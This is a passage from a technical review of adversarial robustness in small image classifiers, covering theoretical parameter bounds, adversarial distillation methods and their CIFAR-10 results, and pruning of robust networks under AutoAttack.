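A counting argument extends this to classifiers that make some errors. For data spread evenly over the grid, some pattern gives every smaller network at least 10% robust error. The same reasoning applies to any family of models whose VC dimension is at most polynomial in the number of parameters.

With the CIFAR-10 dimension and classes 16/255 apart, the minimum for robustness at 8/255, the grid has about 10^3,612 points and the bound is around 10^600 parameters, so the example is very different from photographs. A training set of 50,000 examples would reveal 50,000 of the ups and downs and nothing about the others, so no training method could produce a robust classifier, even with a network large enough to represent one.

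Li and colleagues conjecture that low robust test accuracy comes from the limited expressive power of practical networks, not from the training algorithms. The theorem makes this possible, but it depends on labels near the boundary being as irregular as in the grid. The scaling fit of Bartoldson and colleagues is some evidence against such a strong claim, since more training images raised robust accuracy at a fixed network size.

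### Images on a low-dimensional surface

The exponent falls if the data lie on a smooth surface of dimension k, far below d. Li and colleagues show that a network then needs a number of parameters exponential in k, up to a factor of log d in the exponent, and that a number exponential in k is also necessary in the worst case. Their lower bound, for surfaces that satisfy a curvature condition, is of order

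(2s · √(d/k))^(−k/2)

The estimates of effective dimension from the law of robustness can also be used in this formula. With d = 3,072 and classes 16/255 apart, k = 40 gives a bound of about 160,000 parameters and k = 150 gives about 10^41. If the classes are twice as far apart, the bound for k = 40 falls below one parameter. The formula omits constants, and nobody knows k or the right separation for photographs, so it can't be used to determine whether a phone-sized network is large enough.

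The matching upper bound also assumes a more restricted attacker. Li and colleagues define robustness on a surface so that the attacker may only move an image to another point of that surface, which means every attacked image is still a natural one. FGSM and PGD have no such restriction, and the noise they add usually takes an image off any surface of natural pictures. The reduction in network size from low-dimensional data may therefore not carry over to the attacks in ordinary robustness tests.

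### Distance to the decision boundary

The law of robustness uses the Lipschitz constant, which can be misleading for a classifier. Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten makes the constant ten times larger without changing any label. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) replaces the constant with the distance from an image to the nearest point where the label changes, averaged over the data. It calls this measure average class stability, S.

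Their result is close to the law in form. Suppose the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, the family of classifiers is finite with p = log(number of classifiers) at least n, and the classifiers meet a mild regularity condition. If a classifier's error rate on the training set is lower by η than the best true error rate in the family, then with high probability

S ≤ (3C/η) · √(cp/(nd))

where C is an unspecified constant and c comes from the isoperimetry assumption. A second term takes over when d is small. An average distance that does not shrink as d grows therefore takes on the order of nd parameters. Real networks do form a finite family, and von Berg and colleagues point out that the result also covers quantised networks, whose weights have only a few bits each.

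Using an average answers the objection to the law that a network can be steep in a few places and still be robust almost everywhere, but the constants are still a problem. If 3.3% of the labels are wrong and the family is otherwise perfect, η is at most 0.033, so the factor 3/η is at least 91. The square root is 0.12 for MobileNetV2 if c is 1, so the bound is about 11C. Typical inputs have length 1 on this scale, so the bound is uninformative unless C is small.

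Their experiments used fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers, between 128 and 2,048 units wide, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. They trained each network to at least 99% accuracy on its training images, then enlarged the perturbation of each image until the label changed. The average distance to a label change rose with width and then levelled off, roughly in step with test accuracy. Standard measures based on weight size did not follow test accuracy in this way. The pattern also held for MNIST networks with units that output only 0 or 1.

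These results agree with the theorem but don't test it closely. The theorem gives an upper bound on the distance, and the distance need not rise when the bound rises with p. The widest eight-layer network has about 36 million parameters on CIFAR-10, well below nd. The fully connected networks had a clean accuracy of only about 50% on CIFAR-10. The narrowest eight-layer network, which is the closest to a small classifier that cannot fit its data, is missing from the results because it did not reach 99% training accuracy in 400 epochs.

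### Smooth fitting and the robust generalisation gap

More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, derive one connection between the law and robust generalisation from a short argument. Let f have Lipschitz constant K, and let the attacker move an input by a Euclidean distance of at most ε. The attack changes the output by at most Kε, so the average squared error on attacked training inputs is at most

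(√(clean training error) + Kε)²

On new inputs, the error is at least the noise level σ², with or without an attack. Robust test error therefore exceeds robust training error by at least σ² minus the expression above.

For coin-flip labels of +1 or −1, σ² is 1. A function with a clean training error of 0.25 and Kε = 0.25 has a robust training error of at most 0.75² = 0.56, so the gap is at least 1 − 0.56 = 0.44. A smoother function has a larger guaranteed gap, because its fit to the noise in the training labels holds up better under perturbation but does not help on new data. Under the law, smooth fitting requires many parameters, yet it does not guarantee robust generalisation when labels are noisy.

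More and colleagues then ask how the connection changes the lower bound on K. For all functions with a given K, the bound stays at the order n^(1/d) that Wu and colleagues found, which is close to 1 for images. For functions with a small robust error, the bound also depends on the perturbation budget and the size of that error. It does not depend directly on the number of parameters, so it has no immediate consequence for small networks. The proofs are for squared error, and they leave experiments to future work.

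### Random features: more neurons and less robustness

Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, derived an exact formula for the robust test error of a two-layer network. The first-layer weights are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the N output weights. The inputs are Gaussian, and the true label is a linear function of the input plus noise with variance τ². They trained the network adversarially against Euclidean perturbations of size ε. The formula applies when N, n and d are all large and in fixed proportion.

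Without an attacker, the error is lowest when N/n is infinite, consistent with the usual finding that very large models generalise well. With an attacker, noiseless labels and ε up to 0.5, the error is lowest at a finite N/n above 1 and rises after that. In some settings with many examples per input dimension, the best model has fewer parameters than examples. When ε is 1 or more, the error rises to a peak and then falls, but at every size it stays above the error of a model that always outputs zero. Simulations with d = 100 and n = 300 matched the formula closely.

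The result at ε = 1 is less strange given what an attacker can do to the true rule. Hassani and Javanmard scale the rule so that its output has a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker with ε = 1 can shift that output by 1. With τ² = 0.5, the true rule has an average squared error of 2.63 under attack, while always answering zero gives 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The attack is so strong that always answering zero does better than the true rule, as in the collapse of the small MNIST networks, and extra neurons help little because the best robust answer barely depends on the input.

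Bombari and colleagues found in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* (2023) that random-feature networks stay fragile at every size. One likely reason is that a random-feature model approaches a fixed limiting function as neurons are added. If that function is fragile, every large enough model will be too.

Neither result contradicts the lower bounds. A lower bound such as nd means that a network with fewer parameters cannot fit noisy data smoothly. It does not guarantee that a larger network will, because the larger family also contains fragile functions and training may produce one of them. Hassani and Javanmard add that a robust model may do better by fitting its training data less closely, in which case the law does not apply to it. A model with few parameters can have a small Lipschitz constant because it fits the data loosely.

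The random-feature results are also weak evidence that size hurts image classifiers. Unlike in random-feature models, training adjusts every layer of the networks used in practice, and robust accuracy rose with size in the sweeps on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The true rule in Hassani and Javanmard's model is also linear, so a larger network has nothing extra to learn, whereas classifying photographs takes much more than a linear rule.

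### Representation, optimisation and generalisation

Nakkiran lists three hypotheses for why robust classifiers are hard to obtain: they may need more training examples, take more computation to find, or have to be more complex. These correspond to limits of generalisation, optimisation and representation respectively. Most of the theorems concern representation.

| Result | Limit | Scope |
|---|---|---|
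| Robust fitting takes VC dimension of about nd/2 | Representation, on training data | Worst-case positions of the points |
| Accurate simple classifiers, complex robust ones | Representation | Constructed tasks |
| Exponentially many parameters for unseen data | Representation, on the whole distribution | Worst-case labels |
| Average distance to the boundary limited by √(p/(nd)) | Representation | Only classifiers that fit below the best true error |
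| Smooth fitting of noise leaves a robust gap | Generalisation | Functions of any size, squared error |
| Robust error rising with the number of random features | Generalisation | Only the output layer trained |
| Adversarial training reaches low robust training loss | Optimisation | Very wide networks |

The last row is another theorem by Gao and colleagues, who proved that adversarially training a wide enough ReLU network brings its loss under the training attack close to the lowest robust loss achievable with weights near its starting point. The required width is at least of order d², or about 9.4 million units per layer for CIFAR-10, ignoring constants. For two-layer networks, they also proved that weights with low robust loss exist near the starting point, though the width needed can be exponential in d. These results apply only to the training images, and they note that in practice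 extra capacity helps robust generalisation much less than it helps training.

No comparable guarantee exists for small networks, and large ones can also fail when the theorem's conditions do not hold. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* describes a 2020 experiment in which several input features could separate two classes, some by a simple pattern and others by a more complex one. Below a certain perturbation budget, two-layer networks with 2,000 units per layer became robust using only the simple features. Above it, a classifier needed both kinds of feature to be fully robust, and adversarial training produced networks that gave the same answer for every input, with 50% accuracy.

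## Training experiments: a small network with a robust teacher or more data

Adversarial training is not guaranteed to find the best weights for a small network, so the low robust accuracy of MobileNetV2 and ResNet-18 could come from their training rather than their size. Experimenters can test this by keeping the architecture fixed and changing the training data or the targets. Training a small network to match the predictions of a larger robust one has clearly improved robust accuracy, as has adding millions of generated images to the training data.

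### Adversarial distillation step by step

In adversarial distillation, the large teacher has already gone through adversarial training, and its weights normally stay fixed while the small student learns. For each batch of images, the trainer does the following:

1. Run the teacher on each image x. Its output T(x) is a list of probabilities, one per class, which serves as a soft label. The ordinary hard label y gives the right class a probability of 1 and every other class 0.
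2. Attack the student. Usually this means ten PGD steps that look for an image x′, within the budget, where the student's prediction S(x′) is as far as possible from a target.
3. Compute the loss, (1 − α) · D(S(x), target) + α · D(S(x′), target). Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two lists of probabilities are and is zero when they are equal. The number α sets the weight on attacked images.
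4. Update the student's weights to reduce the loss.

Suppose the teacher gives a blurred photograph of a cat probabilities of 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for everything else, while the student under attack gives 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. In the usual form of the loss, a training step pushes each class's score in proportion to the target probability minus the student's. With the hard label, the push is +0.6 on cat and −0.5 on dog. With the soft label, it is +0.2 and −0.2, and it disappears once the student's probabilities match the teacher's. The student still learns to prefer cat, but it is no longer trained toward certainty on an ambiguous image.

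Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021) report in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* that neither soft labels from an ordinarily trained teacher nor label smoothing, which moves a little probability from the right class to the others, improves robustness. They also point out that TRADES is a form of distillation in which the network is its own teacher, because the second term of its loss pulls the network's predictions on attacked images towards its predictions on clean ones.

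### ARD, RSLAD and AdaAD

The main methods differ in where they use the teacher's predictions and where they keep the hard label. For a hard label, D equals the usual cross-entropy loss. The table leaves out the weights on the two losses.

| Method | The attack maximises | Loss on the clean image | Loss on the attacked image |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | D(S(x′), y) | none | D(S(x′), y) |
| ARD (2020) | D(S(x′), y) | D(S(x), y) | D(S(x′), T(x)) |
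| RSLAD (2021) | D(S(x′), T(x)) | D(S(x), T(x)) | D(S(x′), T(x)) |
| AdaAD (2023) | D(S(x′), T(x′)) | D(S(x), T(x)) | D(S(x′), T(x′)) |

Adversarially robust distillation (ARD) uses the teacher's output in only one of the three places where training needs a label, while RSLAD, from Zi and colleagues, replaces the hard label with the teacher's output in all three.

In RSLAD the target T(x) is the same for every image within the budget, so training pushes the student towards a constant prediction over that region. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Boosting Accuracy and Robustness of Student Models via Adaptive Adversarial Distillation* that this makes the student too smooth and lowers its accuracy. In their method, AdaAD, the teacher also classifies the attacked image, and the attack looks for the point where the two networks disagree most. This adds computation during training only,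 because it requires gradients through the large teacher at every attack step, whereas RSLAD runs the teacher only on the clean image. Zhao, Ng and colleagues (2026) add in *Efficient Robustness for Small Models via Dual Adversarial Distillation with Hybrid Supervision* that adaptive targets make convergence less stable.

*Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation* (2023) describes IGDM, a later method that trains the student to match the teacher's gradients with respect to the image as well as its predictions. Adversarially trained networks are close to linear around each image, so two networks with the same prediction and gradient at an image also approximately agree on nearby images.

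### MobileNetV2 and ResNet-18 under the same training methods

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduce CGARD in *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* and compare it with nine other methods on the same two students. CGARD searches within the perturbation budget for both an image that the student misclassifies and an image on which the teacher gives the correct class at least as much probability as it does on the original. Training then pulls the student's prediction on the first image towards the teacher's predictions on both. The table gives the main results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack.

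| Training method | MobileNetV2 clean | MobileNetV2 robust | ResNet-18 clean | ResNet-18 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.82% | 0.00% | 95.28% | 0.00% |
| PGD | 79.99% | 45.11% | 82.50% | 48.04% |
| TRADES | 80.98% | 46.51% | 82.78% | 47.63% |
| ST | 80.05% | 47.12% | 83.43% | 50.01% |
| ARD | 81.80% | 48.67% | 83.29% | 50.01% |
| RSLAD | 83.11% | 50.28% | 82.98% | 51.49% |
| AdaAD | 83.86% | 49.95% | 84.28% | 52.02% |
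| CGARD | 82.19% | 50.86% | 82.96% | 52.46% |

The teacher, a WideResNet-34-10, has 84.75% clean accuracy and 54.33% robust accuracy. Li and colleagues trained it with squeeze training (ST), which uses no teacher and trains on both high-loss and low-loss neighbours of each image.

ResNet-18 has 4.9 times as many parameters as MobileNetV2, and under PGD training its robust accuracy is 2.9 points higher. Training MobileNetV2 with CGARD distillation instead of PGD raises its robust accuracy by 5.8 points. The distilled MobileNetV2 is 2.8 points more robust than the PGD-trained ResNet-18, with almost the same clean accuracy.

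Part of the 5.8 points comes from PGD training being a weak baseline. CGARD's lead for MobileNetV2 is 3.7 points over ST, the strongest method in the table that does not use a teacher. That is still more than the 2.9 points gained by switching from MobileNetV2 to ResNet-18 under ST. The teacher was also trained with ST, so the table gives ST results for three network sizes, with 47.12% for MobileNetV2, 50.01% for ResNet-18 and 54.33% for the teacher. Distillation closes 3.7 of the 7.2 points between MobileNetV2 and the teacher, and 2.5 of the 4.3 points between ResNet-18 and the teacher.

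On CIFAR-100, MobileNetV2 reaches 23.25% robust accuracy with PGD training and 27.66% with CGARD. ResNet-18, which is five times the size, reaches 24.68% and 28.49%, and the teacher reaches 29.19%. The larger network therefore adds 1.4 points under PGD training and 0.8 under CGARD, while switching from PGD training to CGARD adds about 4 points for either network. The two distilled networks have nearly the same clean accuracy, 56.79% for MobileNetV2 and 56.93% for ResNet-18.

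### Baselines that differ by seven points

The group that proposed CGARD reran all the baselines above. *CARD* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly identical baselines, but it comes from the same group and so is not an independent check. The one clear difference is TRADES on ResNet-18, which has 49.18% in *CARD* and 47.63% in the CGARD paper. *CARD* also includes AdaAD combined with IGDM, a baseline that the CGARD comparison omits. It gives ResNet-18 52.65% from the same teacher, slightly more than CGARD. The method proposed in *CARD* uses the trained student to refine the teacher and then continues training the student. It reaches 53.10%, with 84.06% clean accuracy. For MobileNetV2, CGARD's 50.86% remains the highest from that teacher.

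Lee and Chung (2025) tested both students in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*. Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues (2026) compared methods on a ResNet-18 variant in *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Source | MobileNetV2, PGD | ResNet-18, PGD | MobileNetV2, RSLAD | ResNet-18, RSLAD |
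|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zi and colleagues, best weights | 46.32% | 45.83% | 50.17% | 51.49% |
| Zi and colleagues, final weights | 45.92% | 43.64% | 49.90% | 51.32% |
| Li and colleagues | 45.11% | 48.04% | 50.28% | 51.49% |
| Lee and Chung | 41.54% | 40.85% | 42.56% | 44.42% |
| Takahashi and colleagues | – | 47.76% | – | 51.49% |

The PGD figures for ResNet-18 span seven points, more than twice the advantage that Li and colleagues find for its extra size. MobileNetV2, the smaller network, is slightly more robust than ResNet-18 under PGD training in two of the three papers that trained both. A likely reason is robust overfitting, which tends to reduce the robustness of larger networks more. In the experiments of Zi and colleagues, ResNet-18 lost 2.2 points between its best and final weights, while MobileNetV2 lost only 0.4.

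The RSLAD figures agree much better, except those of Lee and Chung, who used a different kind of teacher. Three papers report exactly 51.49% for ResNet-18, although their clean accuracies differ. Separate training runs rarely agree to the second decimal, so the identical figures are weaker confirmation than they seem.

The ranking of the best methods is also uncertain. CGARD leads the next method by 0.44 points on ResNet-18 and 0.58 on MobileNetV2, but Li and colleagues do not report how much results vary between repeated runs. With 10,000 test images and an accuracy near 50%, sampling error alone is about 0.5 points. The original AdaAD paper reports 54.23% for ResNet-18, higher than any reproduction here, but its setup differs and includes a wider attack search during training. Distillation from a suitable teacher probably brings ResNet-18 to 51–54% and MobileNetV2 to about 50%.

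### Students from 1 to 21 million parameters

Takahashi and colleagues also varied the student's size with the same teacher, a WideResNet-34-10 with 46 million parameters. The table gives their results for information bottleneck distillation, which Kuang and colleagues introduced in 2023. This method trains the student to match the teacher's internal features as well as its predictions.

| Student parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
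|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.87% | 44.29% |
| 5 | 81.91% | 48.82% |
| 11 | 83.62% | 51.78% |
| 21 | 83.93% | 53.52% |

Size still matters after distillation, since the largest student is 9.2 points more robust than the smallest. Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling formula, fitted to undistilled WideResNets, predicts a difference of 9.4 points between 1 and 21 million parameters. The match is partly luck, because 1 million is far below the sizes in their fit, but it suggests that distillation makes small networks more robust without reducing the effect of size.

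MobileNetV2 does better than expected for its parameter count. Zi and colleagues trained it with RSLAD, also using a WideResNet-34-10 trained with TRADES as the teacher, and it reached 50.17% with 2.30 million parameters. This is 1.4 points above the 5-million-parameter student of Takahashi and colleagues. The training methods differ, so the comparison is loose, but a network's design probably matters as well as its size.

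### Stronger teachers that gave weaker students

A more robust teacher does not always produce a more robust student. Zi and colleagues found that a student's robustness rises with the teacher's only up to a point, which they called robust saturation. Lee and Chung later used RSLAD to distill a ResNet-18 from several of the strongest networks on RobustBench in their 2025 paper. They got 46.46% using TRADES without a teacher.

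| Teacher | Teacher's robust accuracy | Student's robust accuracy | Student's loss from robust overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 (Chen, 2021) | 56.94% | 52.21% | 0.15 points |
| WideResNet-70-16 (Rebuffi, 2021) | 64.20% | 50.94% | 0.20 points |
| WideResNet-28-10 (Gowal, 2021) | 63.38% | 41.08% | 7.01 points |
| WideResNet-94-16 (Bartoldson, 2024) | 73.71% | 44.07% | 5.44 points |

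The usual explanation was that the capacity gap between teacher and student had grown too wide. Lee and Chung reject this as a full explanation, because the WideResNet-28-10 in the table is much smaller than the WideResNet-70-16 but produces a student almost ten points weaker than the larger teacher's.

The two groups of teachers differ in how confident their predictions are. On adversarial images generated against the student, the two harmful teachers still put nearly all their probability on one class. The soft label is then almost a hard label, so the student loses the benefit of distillation and overfits as it would under PGD training. To test this, Lee and Chung mixed increasing amounts of the hard label into the Rebuffi teacher's predictions, and the student's predictions under attack varied steadily more from one training set to another.

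Their remedy, SAAD, weights each training image in proportion to the entropy of the teacher's prediction on the attacked version. Entropy is low when a prediction is nearly certain and highest when all classes are equally likely. With the 73.71% teacher, SAAD gives ResNet-18 50.34% and MobileNetV2 49.88%, compared with 44.42% and 42.56% for RSLAD. The strongest teacher is still not the best one, since SAAD reaches 52.69% with a teacher from the Chen family. The pattern is similar on CIFAR-100, where a WideResNet-70-16 teacher with 42.66% robust accuracy produced a ResNet-18 with 27.58%, less than Li and colleagues got from a teacher with 29.19%.

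### Training images that no small student learned

In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) trace the problem to particular training images. They trained 60 copies of each network, using six training methods with ten random starts each, and kept the most robust checkpoint of each copy. They counted the CIFAR-10 training images that all 60 copies got wrong.

| Network | Training images that every copy got wrong | Share of the 50,000 |
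|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 8,979 | 18.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 10.4% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1,697 | 3.4% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 1,559 | 3.1% |

They call these images robustly unlearnable for that network. Most of the images that MobileNetV2 can't learn robustly can't be mislabelled, because larger networks learn many of them. A student trained to match a teacher's confident prediction on such an image can't learn it the way the teacher did, so it memorises incidental details and becomes easier to attack on other images.

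Lee and Chung replaced up to 20% of a set of learnable images with unlearnable ones. As the share of unlearnable images rose, a ResNet-18 trained with PGD or distilled from the Gowal teacher became less robust on test images, while the robustness of one distilled from the Chen teacher stayed stable. They also compared two teachers across five distillation methods. On the unlearnable images, the first teacher's predictions had an average entropy of 0.059, which corresponds to about 99% certainty in one class. The second teacher's had an average entropy of 1.882, roughly an even split between six or seven classes. The students averaged 40.68% robust accuracy with the first teacher and 50.59% with the second. With either teacher, the choice of method changed robust accuracy by only four or five points.

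To choose a teacher, a developer can train one reference network with PGD, note which training images it gets wrong when it is most robust during training, and prefer teachers that are uncertain about those images. In Lee and Chung's tests, a teacher's uncertainty about these images predicted the student's robustness well, whereas the teacher's own robust accuracy was negatively correlated with the student's.

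The theory behind the explanation covers only a two-layer network trained on artificial data with two useful features, where Lee and Chung force the student's weights to ignore one feature. They prove that the student's robust error on images with the other feature then goes to zero if the teacher is uncertain about the images the student cannot interpret, and stays near one half if the teacher is confident about them. The proof assumes the student's limitation, so it is not evidence that MobileNetV2 has one. It also requires an input dimension of at least about n², where n is the number of training images. For CIFAR-10 that is 2.5 billion, and the actual dimension is 3,072.

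"Unlearnable" is also too strong if it means that the network cannot fit the images at all. Under PGD, the students of the overconfident teacher had an average robust accuracy of 42.46% on test images and about 96% on training images, a gap of 53.20 points. They therefore eventually fit most of the difficult images, but at the expense of robust accuracy on test images. The images that MobileNetV2 never learned also explain only part of its errors. They make up 18% of the training set, whereas the distilled MobileNetV2 gets 49% of test images wrong under attack. Much of that error is a failure to generalise, which more data can reduce.

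### Generated images for an 11-million-parameter network

None of the distilled students in the tables above trained on generated images. The best comparison is the ResNet-18 variant from *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal et al., 2021), the same paper the Gowal teacher comes from.

| Training of an 11-million-parameter network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, original images | 82.50% | 48.04% |
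| CGARD, original images | 82.96% | 52.46% |
| CARD with AdaAD and IGDM, original images | 84.06% | 53.10% |
| Generated images, no teacher | 87.35% | 58.50% |

Generated images raised robust accuracy by 10.5 points over PGD training, while distillation raised it by about 5. The best distilled network also has 3.3 points lower clean accuracy than the network trained with generated images. The runs differ in more than their data, so the images may not account for the whole gap between the two approaches, but that gap is several times larger than the differences between distillation methods.

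A teacher trained on generated images did not pass on their full benefit. Lee and Chung distilled a ResNet-18 from the 36-million-parameter network in the Gowal study. Their best result was 50.35%, about 8 points below what a network of similar size reached in the Gowal study by training directly on generated images. A student distilled on the 50,000 original images learns the teacher's behaviour only near those images, and the teacher's predictions for many of them are nearly certain. Using the teacher to label generated images might combine the benefits of distillation and generated data.

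RobustBench has no comparable figure for MobileNetV2, but two rough estimates are possible. If MobileNetV2 trailed ResNet-18 by 1.6 points, as it does after CGARD, it would reach about 57% with generated images. The scaling formula predicts a gap of 4.7 points, which gives about 54%. The true figure could be lower than both, since small networks tend to underfit large generated datasets.

### The gap that training has not closed

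At least 10 points of ResNet-18's shortfall in robust accuracy under PGD training were due to the training and its data, since a network of about the same size reached 58.50%. For MobileNetV2, at least 5.8 points of the shortfall had the same cause. The law of robustness applies to distilled networks too, so these gains show only that the PGD-trained versions were well short of whatever limit their size sets.

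The gap between small and large networks has closed much less, because better training helps large networks too. With ST and the original images, ResNet-18 is 4.3 points behind a network of 46 million parameters. With generated images, the 11-million-parameter network is 4.9 points behind one of 36 million and 7.6 behind one of 267 million. The small and medium-sized networks are both about 9 points more robust than in the ST comparison, but the gap between them is about the same. Distillation appears to close half the gap or more partly because the comparison holds the teacher at its original 54.33%, although a WideResNet-34-10 can reach 56.94%, as the Chen teacher does.

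On current evidence, a network the size of ResNet-18 trails one three or four times larger by 4 to 5 points of robust accuracy when both are trained similarly, and MobileNetV2 trails by somewhat more. Some of this gap may still come from training rather than capacity. Distillation and generated images have each improved the robust accuracy of small networks, and combining a well-chosen teacher with generated images could improve it further.

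## Compression experiments: pruned and quantised networks

Distillation and generated images improve a network whose size is fixed from the start. A developer could instead train a large network and shrink it before putting it in an app, either by pruning, which removes some of the weights, or by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. If small networks do badly under adversarial training mainly because the training goes wrong, as the MNIST experiments suggest, shrinking the network only after training should avoid much of the problem.

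### Train, score, remove, fine-tune

A pruning method produces a mask, which records for every weight whether to keep it. Sparsity is the share of weights removed, so a ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity keeps about 1.1 million of its 11.17 million weights. The usual robustness-aware procedure has four steps:

1. Train the large network adversarially.
2. Give every weight a score for how much it matters.
3. Set the lowest-scoring weights to zero.
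4. Fine-tune, which means continuing adversarial training on the weights that remain.

The simplest pruning score is a weight's absolute value, but a small weight may still matter under attack. *HYDRA* (Sehwag, Wang and colleagues, 2020) therefore learns the scores. It holds the trained weights fixed and keeps only the highest-scoring ones as it adjusts the scores by gradient descent to lower the loss on attacked images. This method found robust subnetworks inside ordinarily trained networks.

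*Adversarial Robustness vs Model Compression, or Both?* prunes networks during adversarial training, using an optimisation method called ADMM. The method keeps a second copy of the weights in which all but the largest are zero, and updates this copy as training goes on. Training reduces the loss on attacked images plus a penalty for the distance between the two copies, so the network has time to adapt before it loses any weights.

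Unstructured pruning removes individual weights anywhere in the network. It preserves accuracy better than structured pruning, which removes whole filters, but ordinary hardware gains little speed from the scattered zeros. Structured pruning leaves a smaller dense network that runs faster on any device.

### Pruned networks and dense networks of the same shape

Filter pruning leaves a dense network, which can be compared directly with a network of the same shape trained from scratch. On MNIST, the 13,514-parameter network almost always collapsed to giving the same answer for every input when trained from scratch. *Adversarial Robustness vs Model Compression, or Both?* reports that pruning a network eight times as wide down to this shape gave 97.31% clean accuracy and 92.16% robust accuracy under PGD. A dense network with 15 times as many parameters reached 91.38% robust accuracy. The smallest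 network can therefore represent a classifier about as robust against PGD as the larger one, so its collapse was a failure of training.

Pruning produces a working small network only if the large one trains successfully. A network twice the width of the small one also collapsed, and so did the network pruned from it. Pruning from sixteen times the width gave 87.79%, less than pruning from eight times.

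The gains on CIFAR-10 were smaller. The table gives results for narrower versions of ResNet-18, with approximate parameter counts. The pruned column shows the most robust result obtained by pruning any larger network.

| Width relative to ResNet-18 | Parameters (millions) | From scratch, clean / PGD | Pruned, clean / PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 0.04 | 57.16% / 34.40% | 64.52% / 38.01% |
| 1/8 | 0.17 | 71.16% / 42.45% | 73.36% / 43.17% |
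| 1/4 | 0.70 | 77.35% / 44.99% | 78.85% / 47.19% |
| 1/2 | 2.8 | 77.26% / 47.28% | 81.83% / 48.00% |
| 1 | 11.17 | 82.71% / 49.31% | – |

Pruning added 0.7 to 3.6 points of robust accuracy, but every pruned network remained less robust than the full ResNet-18. The baselines were reasonably strong, since training continued for up to twice as long if the loss was still falling. But the reported weights were selected by their loss on the test images, which inflates all the figures. Robustness was also tested only with PGD and the C&W attack, not AutoAttack.

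The paper also tested the lottery ticket hypothesis, under which a small network can match a large one if it starts from the right initial weights. The researchers gave small MNIST networks initial weights from larger ones, then trained them adversarially without pruning. At scale 1 this failed for every size of larger network, and at scale 2 it worked for one of three. Inheriting initial weights is therefore not a reliable substitute for training the large network and pruning it.

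### Ten pruning methods under AutoAttack

In *Adversarial Pruning*, Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024) surveyed 26 robustness-aware pruning methods, of which only about ten had been tested with AutoAttack in their original papers. They reran the methods that had usable code on the same networks and tested them at a perturbation size of 8/255. The table gives clean and AutoAttack accuracy for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with unstructured pruning.

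| Method | Dense starting network | 90% removed | 95% removed | 99% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADMM (2019) | 79.06% / 44.42% | 80.54% / 43.68% | 79.33% / 42.56% | 71.17% / 37.21% |
| HYDRA (2020) | 79.28% / 46.92% | 76.74% / 43.34% | 76.16% / 42.45% | 72.21% / 38.80% |
| Robust scratch tickets (2021) | random weights | 60.92% / 14.31% | 56.93% / 16.76% | 48.90% / 15.16% |
| FlyingBird (2022) | – | 80.69% / 46.49% | 77.42% / 46.10% | 75.40% / 42.02% |
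| HARP (2023) | 81.30% / 49.48% | 83.38% / 45.40% | 83.38% / 45.69% | 83.11% / 45.50% |

HARP pruned a network to about 112,000 weights and kept 45.50% robust accuracy, 4 points less than the dense network it started from. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, a dense MobileNetV2 with 2.30 million weights, about twenty times as many, had 45.11% after PGD training. The two figures come from different training recipes.

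HARP and FlyingBird both choose how much to remove from each layer, and Piras and colleagues think this explains the two methods' lead. A test that removed only the smallest weights supports this explanation. At 99% sparsity, robust accuracy was 30.04% when every layer lost the same proportion of its weights and 36.98% when a simple formula set each layer's share. The second result is close to HYDRA's and better than those of several more elaborate methods.

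Structured pruning reduced robust accuracy more. At 90% sparsity, HARP fell to 41.59%, and the best structured method, TwinRep, reached 44.30%. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 pruned with unstructured HARP had 23.35% robust accuracy at 90% sparsity but only 12.56% at 99%, so the small losses on CIFAR-10 do not carry over to harder data.

Robust scratch tickets, introduced by Fu and colleagues in 2021, are subnetworks of a randomly initialised network. The method uses adversarial training to choose which random weights to keep and never trains the weights themselves. It does poorly in the table, but Piras and colleagues got robust accuracy about 15 points below the published figure and could not explain the difference. Even if the published accuracy is right, these subnetworks are more useful as evidence that choosing which weights to keep can by itself produce some robustness than as a practical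 way to build a small classifier.

The benchmark also shows how much PGD can overstate the robustness of pruned networks. The original papers reported PGD accuracies 1.7 to 6.4 points above the AutoAttack results, a gap wider than most differences between methods. Some of this gap may come from retraining the networks. The ranking also depends on the perturbation budget. At 99% sparsity and below, HARP was the most robust against small perturbations, FlyingBird only against those near 8/255, and HYDRA against larger ones.

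### Pruning each layer by its sensitivity

Bai, Tabia and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Adaptive Pruning with Module Robustness Sensitivity*, decide how much of each layer to prune by measuring the layer's sensitivity. They generate adversarial images, change the weights of one layer in the direction that most raises the loss on those images, within a limit proportional to the size of the layer's weights, and take the rise in loss as the layer's sensitivity. They then remove channels from each layer in inverse proportion to its sensitivity and fine-tune the pruned network with TRADES.

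For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Bai and colleagues report 81.15% clean and 46.44% AutoAttack accuracy in their "90%" column, 2.1 points more than TwinRep. But the actual reduction in that column is 84.42%, and other tables in the paper label such figures as cuts in operations, not parameters. The comparison is unfair because TwinRep had 90% of its parameters removed.

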